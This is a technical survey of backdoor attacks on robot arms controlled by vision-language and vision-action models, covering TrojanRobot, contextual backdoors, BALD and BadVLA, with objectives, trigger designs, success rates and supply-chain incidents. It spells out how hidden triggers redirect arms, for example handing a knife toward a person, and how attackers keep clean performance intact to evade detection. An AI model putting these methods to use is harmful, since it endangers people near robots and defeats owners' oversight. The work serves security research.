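# Backdoor attacks on robot arms guided by vision-language models, in simulators and on physical hardware

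## How vision-language models control robot arms, and what a backdoor in one is

In a backdoor attack on a robot arm, someone plants a hidden behaviour in the arm's control software before the arm goes into service. The arm works normally until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears, such as a yellow CD on the table. It then carries out the hidden behaviour. Most recent work on these attacks concerns arms that take instructions in everyday language and perceive their surroundings through a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together as input and outputs text or locations within the image.

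In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) described a backdoor that they had triggered on a physical arm. They knew of only two earlier backdoor attacks on robots of this type, both confined to simulators. A simulator usually leaves out much of the glare, camera noise and slipping grippers of a real workbench, so a success rate measured there may not carry over to hardware. Whether it does depends partly on which of two main ways engineers use to build the robot.

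### A policy made of separate parts

In robotics, a policy is a program that turns observations into actions. A modular policy combines separate parts, such as a language model that plans, a vision-language model that finds objects, and a library of ready-made movements. Wang and colleagues built one around a UR3e, a six-jointed arm made by Universal Robots, and gave it eighteen everyday instructions, including "Put rubbish in bin".

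The sentence goes first to the planner, which in this system is the commercial language model GPT-4-turbo. The planner has a fixed prompt with examples of how to break up a task. It produces a sequence of steps (grasp the rubbish, move to the bin, let go) and text naming the objects the robot must locate, here the rubbish and the bin. The object finder receives this text with the current camera image and returns a position in the image for each name. Software then converts those positions into places the arm can reach, using a calibration between camera and arm that the engineers did beforehand.

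The movement functions then run in order. The library holds a few basic ones, typically for grasping, moving to a position and placing. Grasping and placing operate the gripper, while moving needs coordinates from the finder. In some policies the planner writes a short program that calls these functions, while in others it only lists their names and a fixed program calls them.

No later step in this chain checks the finder's answer. The movement functions receive only numbers, so if the numbers for "rubbish" are really those of the bin, the gripper closes on the bin.

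Engineers choose the finder from two families of model. An open-vocabulary detector, such as OWLv2, is built only for finding objects. It compares a short phrase with many regions of an image and returns a scored box around each of the best matches. "Open-vocabulary" means that the phrase can be almost anything, whereas older detectors could find only the fixed classes in their training data. A large VLM, such as MiniGPT-v2 or Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, is a general model that can also describe pictures and answer questions about them. When asked where the rubbish is, it writes a location in its reply. The general model probably does better when the words need interpretation. For example, "rubbish" does not name a particular shape, and another of the eighteen instructions asks the robot to pick up a wallet that is about to fall.

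The choice of model for locating objects greatly affects how many tasks the robot completes. With the same arm and planner, and without a backdoor, Wang and colleagues' robot completed 16 of the 18 tasks using Qwen-vl-max, 80% using a later version of that model, and about 35% using OWLv2. Model family alone does not explain the gap, since MiniGPT-v2 is also a large VLM and had the lowest completion rate, at 31%.

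### A single network from camera to movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model replaces the whole chain with one trained network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) lists π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA as examples. Developers generally start with a VLM, which already connects words with pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. In many of these recordings, a person is controlling the robot.

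A vision-language model controlling a robot arm takes an instruction, such as "put the rubbish in the bin", and the latest camera image, and outputs a small movement, such as a few millimetres forward and a slight turn of the wrist with the gripper open. OpenVLA produces each component of the movement as a token, much as a language model produces a word. Other models generate a short stretch of continuous motion at once. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the rubbish is in the bin or the attempt has failed.

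This loop contains no list of objects or coordinates for the bin. In a modular policy, an attacker can alter the text that passes between two parts, but an engineer who suspects tampering can read that text. To attack a VLA model, he has to change the network's weights, the numbers set during training, and the effect appears as motion with no readable step before it.

Engineers also combine the two designs. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a VLM that plans and can call either a VLA model or user-written functions (Byrne and Xia, 2025, *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*). Google DeepMind (2025) showed the combination on a larger version of the rubbish task, in which one model planned and another acted to sort items into compost, recycling and trash bins.

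### Both designs in late 2026

This combined form has reached factory trials. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the laboratory's most capable VLA model. In a proof-of-concept trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), a separate reasoning model handled the workflow while the VLA model moved the arms and hands. Google has not disclosed how many attempts the 96% covers, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

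General-purpose language models can now act as planners and also write their own control code instead of choosing from a fixed library. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, it had five practice episodes and was then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It fitted a part onto a conveyor cart every time, but nearly every attempt by every model to load a dishwasher failed, with only five dishes placed in the rack across 90 episodes.

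Results on physical robots are lower, though the tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. The robotics company XDOF ran GPT-6.2 Astra on a two-armed robot, thirty times on each of sixteen tasks. The average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier (量子位, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). The evaluation company Playground ranks two language models above every dedicated robot model in its index (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). On one benchmark with real robots, however, the best of them fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

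The plain three-part policy looks weaker by comparison. When Toropov had GPT-6 Astra select predefined movements from their text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on a simple test, but the same model reached 90% on a harder test when it steered the robot directly from camera images. This was a small test by a vendor, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the policy that Wang and colleagues attacked is probably no longer the strongest way to control an arm. In the newer two-model systems, one model does still pass instructions to another, which is the feature the attack exploited.

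### What a backdoor is

Training adjusts a network's weights so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a backdoored network there are two kinds of desired output, and Wang and colleagues give the standard objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x),\, y)\big] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(\mathcal{A}(x)),\, y_t)\big]$$

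Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an input such as a camera image with an instruction, and $y$ is the correct output. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples.

The first term is the training loss that an honest developer would minimise alone. It is small when the network gives the right answer on clean inputs. In the second term, $\mathcal{A}$ adds the trigger to the input, for instance by placing the CD on the table before the picture is taken, and $y_t$ is the output the attacker wants. This term is small only when the network gives that output on triggered inputs. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The trigger works unreliably if $\lambda$ is too low, but if it is too high, ordinary performance may suffer, which could reveal the attack.

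In a modular policy, $y_t$ might be a wrong object name, and in a VLA model it might be a wrong movement. A targeted attack uses a specific $y_t$ to produce a chosen wrong action, such as handing the rubbish to a person. An untargeted attack only makes the task fail, so the second term of its objective favours any departure from the correct movement.

The formula describes a network that the attacker trains, but someone who assembles a modular policy for a customer can instead leave all of its models unchanged and add an extra one, as Wang and colleagues do. They therefore also define a robot backdoor by the behaviour of the whole policy. The probability that the robot departs from the intended sequence of actions must stay below some small value when the trigger is absent, and the probability that it carries out the attacker's sequence must be above some large one when the trigger is present.

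### Adversarial patches and jailbreaks

Two better-known attacks can affect a robot in ways similar to a backdoor. An adversarial patch is a pattern, often printed, that an attacker has computed to make a trained model misread the scene around it. A jailbreak is a text prompt that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. Both act only at run time, on a model nobody has tampered with.

An adversarial patch exploits an error already in the model. The attacker has to search for a pattern that triggers the error, and the result tends to look odd. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and can choose its trigger, such as a pen or a toy block that no one in the room would notice. A jailbreak puts the malicious content in the instruction, so someone has to give the robot that instruction. With a backdoor triggered by an object, the instruction can be harmless and can come from the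 victim.

Wang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are easy to detect and that most adversarial attacks on robots remain digital. The claim about jailbreaks now looks too confident. Google DeepMind released a test set called ASIMOV-Jailbreak alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, with hundreds of prompts disguised as normal requests. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the laboratory's reasoning model from July 2026, resisted only 82% of them. The newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%. Even that score gives no assurance about backdoors, because the test measures resistance to hostile instructions, and a backdoored robot can misbehave when the instruction is harmless.

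### Clean success rate and attack success rate

Researchers use two measures to evaluate a backdoor. The clean success rate, which some papers call clean accuracy, is the share of tasks the robot completes when no trigger is present. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. For Wang and colleagues, that outcome is an action the attacker specified.

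ASR and clean success rate can each mislead when reported alone. If a policy swaps "rubbish" and "bin" in every trial, with or without the trigger, its ASR is 100%, but its clean success rate on that task is zero, so the owner would quickly notice the fault. A policy with a well-hidden backdoor can have as high a clean success rate as a policy with no backdoor.

The clean success rate also needs a baseline, which is the same robot's rate before the tampering. The OWLv2 version of the UR3e policy completed about 35% of its tasks without a backdoor. If it completed a third of them with one, its owner would have no reason to suspect anything. The same drop to a third would be obvious in the Qwen-vl-max version, which started at 89%.

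On a physical arm, the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how well the robot performs ordinary tasks. After the attacker's instruction has replaced the user's, the arm still has to find, reach and grip something, and a robot that fails two ordinary tasks in three will probably fail many of the attacker's as well. A low ASR may therefore mean that the trigger did not work, or only that the robot is unreliable. In untargeted attacks, an unreliable robot can make the ASR too high, because it often fails for reasons unrelated to the trigger and those failures may be counted as successful attacks. Some papers correct for this with a normalised ASR, computed from the relative fall in task success under the trigger. ASRs from two papers are comparable only if both papers counted the same thing.

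## How a poisoned perception module redirects the arm

The attack on the UR3e adds one component, a poisoned perception module, between the planner and the object finder. The planner, the object finder and the movement library are unmodified. The module alters the planner's object names when the trigger is in view and otherwise passes them through unchanged. *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a later, retitled version of the TrojanRobot paper, gives the fullest account of the design.

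### The detour between planner and finder

Without the attack, the planner sends the finder the camera image and text about the objects to locate. The image has the same form for every finder, but the wording of the text varies with the finder and the planner, so a module that could edit only one text format would be useless in most robots.

Wang and colleagues get round this with a second language model, GPT-4o by default, which handles the text on either side of the module. Suppose the user says "Give the knife to the human", one of their eighteen test instructions. The data then moves as follows:

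1. The planner writes a request for the finder that mentions the knife and the human.
2. The text-handling model reduces the request to an ordered list of names: knife, human.
3. The module takes this list and the camera image, and returns a list of its own.
4. The text-handling model writes the returned names back into the planner's request.
5. The finder receives the edited request with the original image, and outputs a position for each name.

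If the module has changed a name, the later parts still work correctly but pass the error on to the arm, because they don't have the user's instruction to check their input against. The planner has the instruction, but it has already finished by then.

Changing the object's name also redirects the arm more reliably than changing its coordinates would, because the finder then returns accurate coordinates for another real object. Shifting the coordinates by a few centimetres mostly makes the grasp fail. The attack therefore works better with an accurate finder, and on the physical arm every version of it succeeded more often with the two Qwen finders than with OWLv2 or MiniGPT-v2.

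Swapping two names probably works only if the policy matches positions to movements by their order in the list. If the perception module returned each position with its name attached, and the grasping function looked up the one labelled "knife", reversing the list would change nothing.

### Two formal conditions

Wang and colleagues state what the module has to do as two conditions on the finder's output. Write $\Omega$ for the module, $\Theta$ for the finder and $\pi$ for the policy that contains them. Let $O$ be any output the finder might give, such as the position of the knife. When no trigger is present, the module must have a "neutral relationship" to the finder:

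$$\mathcal{P}(\Theta \to O \mid \Omega, \pi) = \mathcal{P}(\Theta \to O, \pi) \quad \text{for every } O$$

The left side is the probability that the finder outputs $O$ with the module installed, and the right side is the probability without it. The finder should even make the same mistakes at the same rate. If OWLv2 misses the knife in half of all scenes without the module, it should still miss the knife in half of them with the module installed.

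When the trigger is present, the module must have a "perturbative relationship" to the finder:

$$\mathcal{P}(\Theta \to \mathcal{K} \mid \Omega, \pi) = \mathcal{P}(\Theta \to O, \pi), \quad \mathcal{K} \neq O$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is a different output, such as the position of the human. The equation requires the wrong output to be as probable as the right one used to be. The paper states it for all $\mathcal{K}$ and $O$, which is too strong, because with three or more possible outputs, all of them would need the same probability. The equation makes sense for a particular pair, where $O$ is the output the user wants and $\mathcal{K}$ is the attacker's replacement.

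On that reading, the condition also means that the attack can be at most about as reliable as the robot was before.

Keeping the arm's behavior unchanged when there is no trigger is harder than it looks. The request still passes through the text-handling model twice, and careless rewording could confuse the finder. A false detection of the trigger could also confuse it. On the physical arm, the average success rate without the trigger fell from 59% to 50% with one version of the module but did not change with two others.

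### A trained module and an instructed one

There are two ways of building the module. In what Wang and colleagues call the vanilla scheme, it is moondream2, a small open-source VLM that the attacker has fine-tuned (trained further) to copy the list of names on a clean scene and to rotate it by one place when a yellow CD is in view. Rotation moves the last name to the front, so a list of two simply swaps. Leaving out the breakdown into tokens, the attacker minimises

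$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{clean}} \log \mathcal{P}_\theta(V \mid V, I) \;-\; \sum_{\text{triggered}} \log \mathcal{P}_\theta(V' \mid V, I_t)$$

where $V$ is the list of names, $V'$ is the rotated list, $I$ is an image of a clean scene and $I_t$ is an image with the trigger in it. This is the general backdoor objective given earlier with $\lambda = 1$, where copying the list is the correct output and rotating it is the attacker's. The fine-tuning changes only the language part of the model and leaves the vision part alone, so the model learns a new response to things that its vision part could already represent.

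All of this happens on the attacker's own data, so Wang and colleagues call the attack "policy-training-data-free". The term requires that the training set of every model in the original policy stay the same, $\mathcal{D}_i' = \mathcal{D}_i$. Any attack that works by adding a component meets this definition automatically, since the added component's poisoned data does not count. The definition is still useful because it picks out attacks that work on a robot built from other companies' closed models.

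A small model fine-tuned on a narrow set of scenes generalises poorly. In tests on photographs from the arm's camera, the vanilla module returned the intended list in only about a third of triggered scenes. The prime scheme replaces this module with a large general VLM, GPT-4o in the main experiments, and requires no training. The attacker gives the model a hidden system prompt, an instruction that comes before every input. The prompt describes the trigger in words and specifies what to do with the list when the trigger is visible.

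The prompt specifies a yellow CD because "CD" alone would fit any disc in the room. Even with a more exact description, GPT-4o sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for the trigger "blue block". The finder can also confuse the trigger with the object named in the instruction. If the instruction is "Stack the square block on top of the car" and the trigger is also a block, the arm may pick up the trigger.

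The prime scheme did better on the physical arm, with average ASRs of 35% to 56% depending on the attack, against 17% for the vanilla scheme. It is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because GPT-4o is just following its instructions and there are no altered weights to inspect or retrain. The robot as a whole is backdoored because its owner cannot see those instructions. The company hosting the large model can see them, however, and might block them. The vanilla module could run on the robot's own computer, with no outside company involved.

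### Giving the knife to the human

With the prime scheme, an attacker can request any change to the list that he can describe. Wang and colleagues designed three such attacks. For "Give the knife to the human", the planner's steps are to grasp the first object, move to the second and let go. The table shows how each attack affects this instruction. In the intentional attack, the attacker chooses the object, and the table uses a cup as an example.

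| Attack | Trigger | Names the finder receives | What the arm attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | knife, human | Picks up the knife and takes it to the person |
| Permutation | Blue block | human, knife | Grasps at the person, then moves to the knife |
| Stagnation | Textured pen | knife, knife | Grasps the knife and releases it where it was |
| Intentional | Yellow CD | knife, cup | Picks up the knife and takes it to the cup |

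The permutation attack is alarming here because one of the two swapped names refers to a person. With "Put the fruit to the plate", the same swap would only make the arm try to put the plate on the fruit. The attacker causes the swap, but its effect depends on the victim's next instruction.

Rotating a longer list of objects can produce commands that no arm could carry out. One test instruction asks the robot to move a square block to the weighing scales and then place it on the table, which gives the list "square block, weighing scales, square block, table". After rotation, the arm must grasp the table and move it to the block, then grasp the scales and move them to the block. This ruins the task, but the attacker is unlikely to have chosen that outcome.

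The stagnation attack is the mildest of the three and perhaps the easiest to mistake for a fault, because the knife ends up where it started, just as it does when a gripper misses. Anyone scoring the attack therefore has to check that the gripper went to the knife twice.

The intentional attack lets the attacker replace only the last name in the list with one he chooses. When the list has two objects, he decides where the arm puts the first one, but the user's instruction still determines what it picks up. The object he names must be in the scene for the finder to locate it. Wang and colleagues chose objects that do not feature in common tasks, which guarantees that the replacement differs from every name the user gave.

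Permutation and stagnation cannot affect an instruction with a single object. For "Take the lid off", the list contains only "lid", and neither rotating the list nor replacing every name with the first changes it. The arm takes the lid off even with the trigger in view. Three other instructions among the eighteen have only one object: turn off the light, open the bottle cap and push the green button. Either attack can therefore succeed on at most 14 of the 18 instructions, or 78%. GPT-4o reached that figure for both attacks in the photograph tests, so it carried them out on every instruction where they could work. The intentional attack has no such limit, because the only name in a list of one is also the last, and in that case the attacker does choose what the arm handles.

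### Why poisoning the training data fits badly

In most earlier backdoor research, the attacker slips altered examples into the victim's training data. Wang and colleagues argue that this approach does not suit modular policies, partly because their perception modules vary. Large VLMs and open-vocabulary detectors have different losses and training procedures, so data poisoned for one is unlikely to work on the other.

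Access to the training data is a bigger obstacle. Many robot builders do not train the planner or the finder. Instead, they send requests over the internet to models such as GPT-4-turbo and Qwen-vl-max, and an outsider cannot access the data OpenAI or Alibaba uses to train them.

Even a successful poisoning may not affect the arm, because a backdoor in one part changes only that part's output, and later parts can reinterpret or ignore the change. Attacks on language models that control robots provide some evidence for this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large pretrained models, describes work in which poisoning a model's structured commands was more reliable than poisoning its reasoning in ordinary language. The structured commands survived translation into robot actions. TrojanRobot similarly avoids much of the problem, since the finder acts directly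 on object names.

These reasons hold for a robot built on closed, hosted models, but they are weaker where builders run their own. MiniGPT-v2, for example, is open-source, so an attacker who knew that a particular customer used it could poison a copy. That copy would not let the attacker target every finder, as a single poisoned module would, but the attacker might not need to.

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) describes a similar attack on the planning side. The attacker fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on poisoned instructions, then distributes it. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a language model. A company loads it into a model that runs on its own computers and issues commands through ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. A trigger phrase then makes the model output malicious commands. Poisoning the training data works here because the company chose to run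 weights that a stranger trained.

### Who could install the module

The TrojanRobot paper has changed its assumptions about the attacker's access. The September 2025 version assumes that the victim outsources the whole policy to an untrusted provider. *Robot Collapse* assumes less access. The attacker has one model of his own, can get it into the policy as a third-party module, and can place the trigger object in front of the camera. He doesn't need to know the other models' weights, architecture or training data.

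The newer version is not quite consistent about how the module gets into the victim's system. In the introduction, victims obtain individual models from untrusted providers, but in the threat model they still outsource the integration of several modules. The difference matters because this module works only if someone places it between the planner and the finder. Whoever does the integration decides which messages go where, but a supplier of one fixed module does not.

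If the customer does that wiring, the module needs an apparently innocent purpose. It might be presented as a tool that turns a vague word such as "rubbish" into phrases a detector can handle. That is plausible, given how badly OWLv2 did on the eighteen tasks, but Wang and colleagues tested the module in a policy they had assembled themselves. They measured what happens once the module is installed, but not how likely a customer is to install it.

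Other recent papers assume the attacker has different access. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, the attacker can tamper only with fine-tuning, not with the prompts at run time or the robot's communications. This assumption is narrower and probably more realistic, since it is normal for developers to load adapters. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the attacker runs the language model that controls the robot and offers it as a hosted service, much like a customised GPT from OpenAI's GPT Store. The user sends instructions but can't see the model or the provider's prompt. This resembles the prime scheme, except that the hidden prompt is in the controller and the trigger is in the robot's own past actions.

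TrojanRobot's backdoor activates when the camera sees a trigger object, such as a blue block or a yellow CD. A remote attacker needs an accomplice to place the object, or has to choose one that will turn up anyway, which may then also turn up during testing. A trigger based on the robot's past actions avoids this difficulty because nobody has to place anything in the scene.

The surveys *SoK* and *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) both class TrojanRobot as a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches the victim through something obtained from a supplier. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* treats attacks through examples and instructions in a prompt as a separate category. The prime scheme belongs in both categories, because a supplier delivers it and a prompt makes it work.

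### Why not write ordinary malware?

Anyone who can install this module can already run code inside the robot's control system. The attacker could leave out the VLM and write a simple rule, such as one that swaps the two names after a certain date or whenever the instruction mentions a knife. That rule would work every time, so it seems a better choice than a neural network that responds to its trigger in a third of photographs.

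Wang and colleagues reply that the module has to recognise the trigger from raw images. A CD on a table reaches the module as an array of pixels, and no simple rule can identify it from every angle and in every light. They want a visual trigger because existing filters are more likely to catch a suspicious word in an instruction than an ordinary object on a table.

The reply explains why the module contains a vision model, but not why the backdoor has to be in that model. An unmodified detector could report whether the CD is present, and ordinary code could then redirect the arm. The prime scheme comes close to this, since it uses an unmodified GPT-4o and a written rule.

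A trained backdoor is easier to hide than a conditional rule in code, because an auditor who reads the code will find the rule, but the weights of a fine-tuned model contain no readable condition. Only the vanilla scheme has this advantage, and it is much the weaker of the two schemes on a physical arm. In the prime scheme, the condition is a sentence in plain English, which stays secret only while the attacker keeps it on a server that the customer cannot inspect.

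How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the attacker controls. It seems close to decisive against the September 2025 threat model, because an attacker who builds the entire policy can command any movement directly and has little reason to mislead the finder. It is much weaker against a supplier whose module can only exchange object names with the rest of the system, since he cannot command the motors and altering names is about the most he can do.

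An attacker could get the same result without a malicious supplier. *SoK* treats man-in-the-middle attacks as a separate risk, in which someone tampers with the messages between a robot and an outside service but not with the models. If the planner sends its request to a hosted finder, an intruder on that connection could also edit the names. The intruder would still need a way to see the scene to use a visual trigger.

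### Supply-chain attacks on AI and robotics software in 2026

Tampered AI software has reached large numbers of developers in 2026, though the recorded cases involved ordinary malware. The closest parallel is LiteLLM, an open-source tool that relays programs' requests to many different language models. Its position between program and model is rather like the poisoned module's position between planner and finder.

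On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes and traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks*, by the security company VicOne, puts the exposure at roughly three hours and attributes the campaign to a group known as TeamPCP. It also says the campaign was discovered only because a flaw in the malware caused a crash.

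In response, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, and published the first clean version from it on 30 March (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). This did not prevent a second attack on 21 October, when the project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026) with a signature that customers would have found valid if they had checked it.

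Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company accidentally published a master key in May and removed the file but never revoked the key. An attacker used it to take control of the project's code repositories. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach.

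In November, attackers took over the official PyPI package of Microsoft's Agent Framework and released two malicious versions in about half an hour, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes a program that ran every time Python started and looked for credentials to Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's automation service.

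The attackers in both the October and November cases wanted credentials, and there is no sign that they altered any model's behaviour. They could perhaps have done so. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the October malware could also load further code from elsewhere, and code running inside LiteLLM is well placed to edit the requests that pass through it. These incidents make it more believable that an attacker could deliver a poisoned module. They also support the objection about ordinary malware, because attackers with this kind of access chose a conventional program that got results within hours.

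There is less evidence for robots themselves. VicOne points to CVE-2026-1442, a flaw that let outsiders access the keys protecting a robot's firmware packages. An attacker could use those keys to build an update that contains a backdoored model and passes the robot's integrity checks. VicOne cites no case of anyone doing this. Its example of a warehouse fleet that ignores obstacles near a yellow floor marker is hypothetical, and the company has a commercial interest in the threat.

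VicOne recommends comparing a model's weights with a known good copy before each update. This would detect weights that someone swapped during delivery to the robot, but it would miss the backdoor in *Robot Collapse*, which is in the supplier's module from the start and therefore also in the reference copy.

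## Backdoor experiments in simulators

Robotics researchers usually test a policy in a simulator before running it on a real arm. The simulator calculates how the arm and the objects move, and draws what the robot's camera would see. Most of the early backdoor experiments on robots that use language models were run in simulators. They first targeted the planner, whereas TrojanRobot misleads the object finder.

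### Poisoned examples in the planner's prompt

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, attacked policies in which a planner writes a short program. They poisoned four of the eight worked examples in the planner's prompt. In each poisoned example, the instruction contained an ordinary word, such as "put", and the program called a function with a harmless name. The attacker supplies this function, and the user cannot see its code. When the function runs, it checks the camera image for a chosen object and takes over if it finds one.

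The attack therefore has two triggers. The word makes the planner include the bad function, and the object makes that function misbehave. Over 20 rounds, one language model evaluated the resulting programs and another reworded the examples so that they produced the defect more reliably. The defect is in effect the plain conditional rule that TrojanRobot's attacker could have used instead.

The first test used ProgPrompt, a planner for household chores, in a simulated home called VirtualHome. The trigger object was a blue mobile phone on the coffee table, which the backdoored robot was supposed to throw away. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the planner, the attack success rate (ASR) was 82.5%. Liu and colleagues define ASR as the share of cases with both the trigger word and the trigger object in which the robot carried out the malicious behaviour. In 7.5% of cases, the planner wrote the backdoored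 program even though the instruction contained no trigger word.

Without any attack, the same robot completed only 18% of its tasks, so it was far better at the attacker's task than at the user's. The attacker's action is a function written in advance, so the planner probably has to do little more than call it, while the user's task requires the whole plan to be correct.

The paper's "clean accuracy" for ProgPrompt consists of three measures. Under the attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 18% to 16%, the share of goal conditions met from 42% to 39%, and the share of planned steps that could run from 68% to 66%. Only the share of tasks completed corresponds to the clean success rate on the UR3e, so comparing "clean accuracy" across the two papers can easily mislead.

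The second test is closer to the UR3e. VoxPoser controls a simulated arm by writing programs that map where the gripper should go and what it should avoid, and Liu and colleagues put the backdoor in the function that makes the maps. Across 13 tasks in the RLBench simulator, the ASR was 83.3%, and the clean success rate fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. All the percentages in this test are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about thirty trials per setting, so the 3.4-point drop in clean success would be a single trial.

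Liu and colleagues report that their attack on VoxPoser beat others by 36.6 percentage points, but this figure leaves out the strongest competitor, ICLAttack, which they adapted from text classification. ICLAttack had an attack success rate of 66.7%, so their lead over it was 16.6 points. ICLAttack's main weakness was that it made the planner write the backdoored program half the time when no trigger word was present.

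### The vehicle tests

The contextual attack often counts as simulation-only work. That is true for arms, but Liu and colleagues also ran it on two real vehicles.

The first was a Jetbot, a small open-source robot car, on an indoor model road. It had to keep to its lane, avoid the car in front, or park. The instructions contained words such as "slowly", and the trigger object was a "helmet dog" measuring 122 by 173 millimetres, placed outside the lanes. Each task had 20 runs with the trigger and 20 without. The ASRs for the three tasks were 100%, 90% and 95%. Without the trigger object, the car still failed in 20% to 25% of runs, so a few of the triggered failures might have happened anyway, but too few to explain the difference.

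The second vehicle was a full-size self-driving chassis in a closed test zone. The driver's instruction was to go straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. The vehicle hit the box in 8 of 10 runs with an A4-sized version of the trigger, and stopped every time without it. According to its camera records, it detected the trigger in exactly those 8 runs. In the other two, distance and angle made the trigger too hard to detect. In 3 of the 8 collisions, the vehicle started to brake, but only in the last half-second.

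These results are as good as the simulated ones, and better in some cases. But we can learn little from them about arms, because driving into a box requires only that the wheels keep turning, while a redirected arm still has to find something and grip it.

### Driving scenarios and knives on beds

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also covers driving extensively. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 as planners for cars and household robots. They assumed that the attacker publishes the tampered model and that users download it because it performs well. Their attack, BALD, has three versions, each with a different kind of trigger.

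Word injection, which puts a rare phrase into the planner's input, worked nearly every time, but the attacker has to break into the running system to insert the phrase. Scenario manipulation needs no such access because the trigger is a situation, such as a grey rubbish bin at the roadside. It succeeded between 65% and 90% of the time. In the third attack, the attacker plants trigger words in a database that the planner consults, and the planner retrieves them when it encounters a similar situation. This attack also worked nearly every time.

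A trigger that consists of a situation is vague, so the backdoor could easily activate in the wrong scene. To reduce this risk, Jiao and colleagues included training scenes that differ slightly from the trigger scene and paired them with harmless responses.

BALD gives limited evidence about robot arms. Its planners receive a written description of the scene instead of the image, so the attack avoids most of the difficulty of recognising an object. Only one of its three test beds, VirtualHome, involves a household robot, and the backdoor makes that robot put a knife on a bed. The other two are HighwayEnv, a driving simulator, and nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

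### TrojanRobot in simulation

Wang and colleagues also tested TrojanRobot on four simulated policies. The prime scheme, which uses a large general VLM with a hidden prompt, had attack success rates of 0.86 to 0.90. The vanilla scheme, which uses a small fine-tuned model, reached 0.38. Both schemes succeeded roughly half as often on the UR3e.

Most of the vanilla scheme's failures in simulation probably came from the module rather than the arm, which is consistent with the scheme's poor results on photographs. The prime scheme's scores and the contextual attack's similar scores of 82.5% and 83.3% measure different things. The contextual attack needs both a trigger word and an object, and then runs the attacker's code, whereas TrojanRobot needs only the object and relies on the rest of the policy to carry out the altered instruction.

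### BadVLA's two training stages

Researchers mostly test backdoors in VLA models on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects on a table. Experiments generally use four suites of ten tasks each. One suite varies the objects' positions, another the objects themselves, and a third the goal. The fourth, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, has tasks with many steps.

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in a running robot, shows how differently three attacks can affect a robot told to put a tin of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects. Under GoBA, it picks up a box labelled as toxic. Under DropVLA, it approaches the right object but the gripper opens.

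Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, assume that the attacker is an outside company that a customer hires to train the model, so it can change the training procedure as well as the data. They divide the model into a perception part, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and the remaining parts, which turn features into movements.

The first stage trains only the perception part. A frozen copy of the original model, $f_{\text{ref}}$, serves as the reference, and the attacker minimises

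$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f_\theta(T(x_i,\delta))-f_\theta(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

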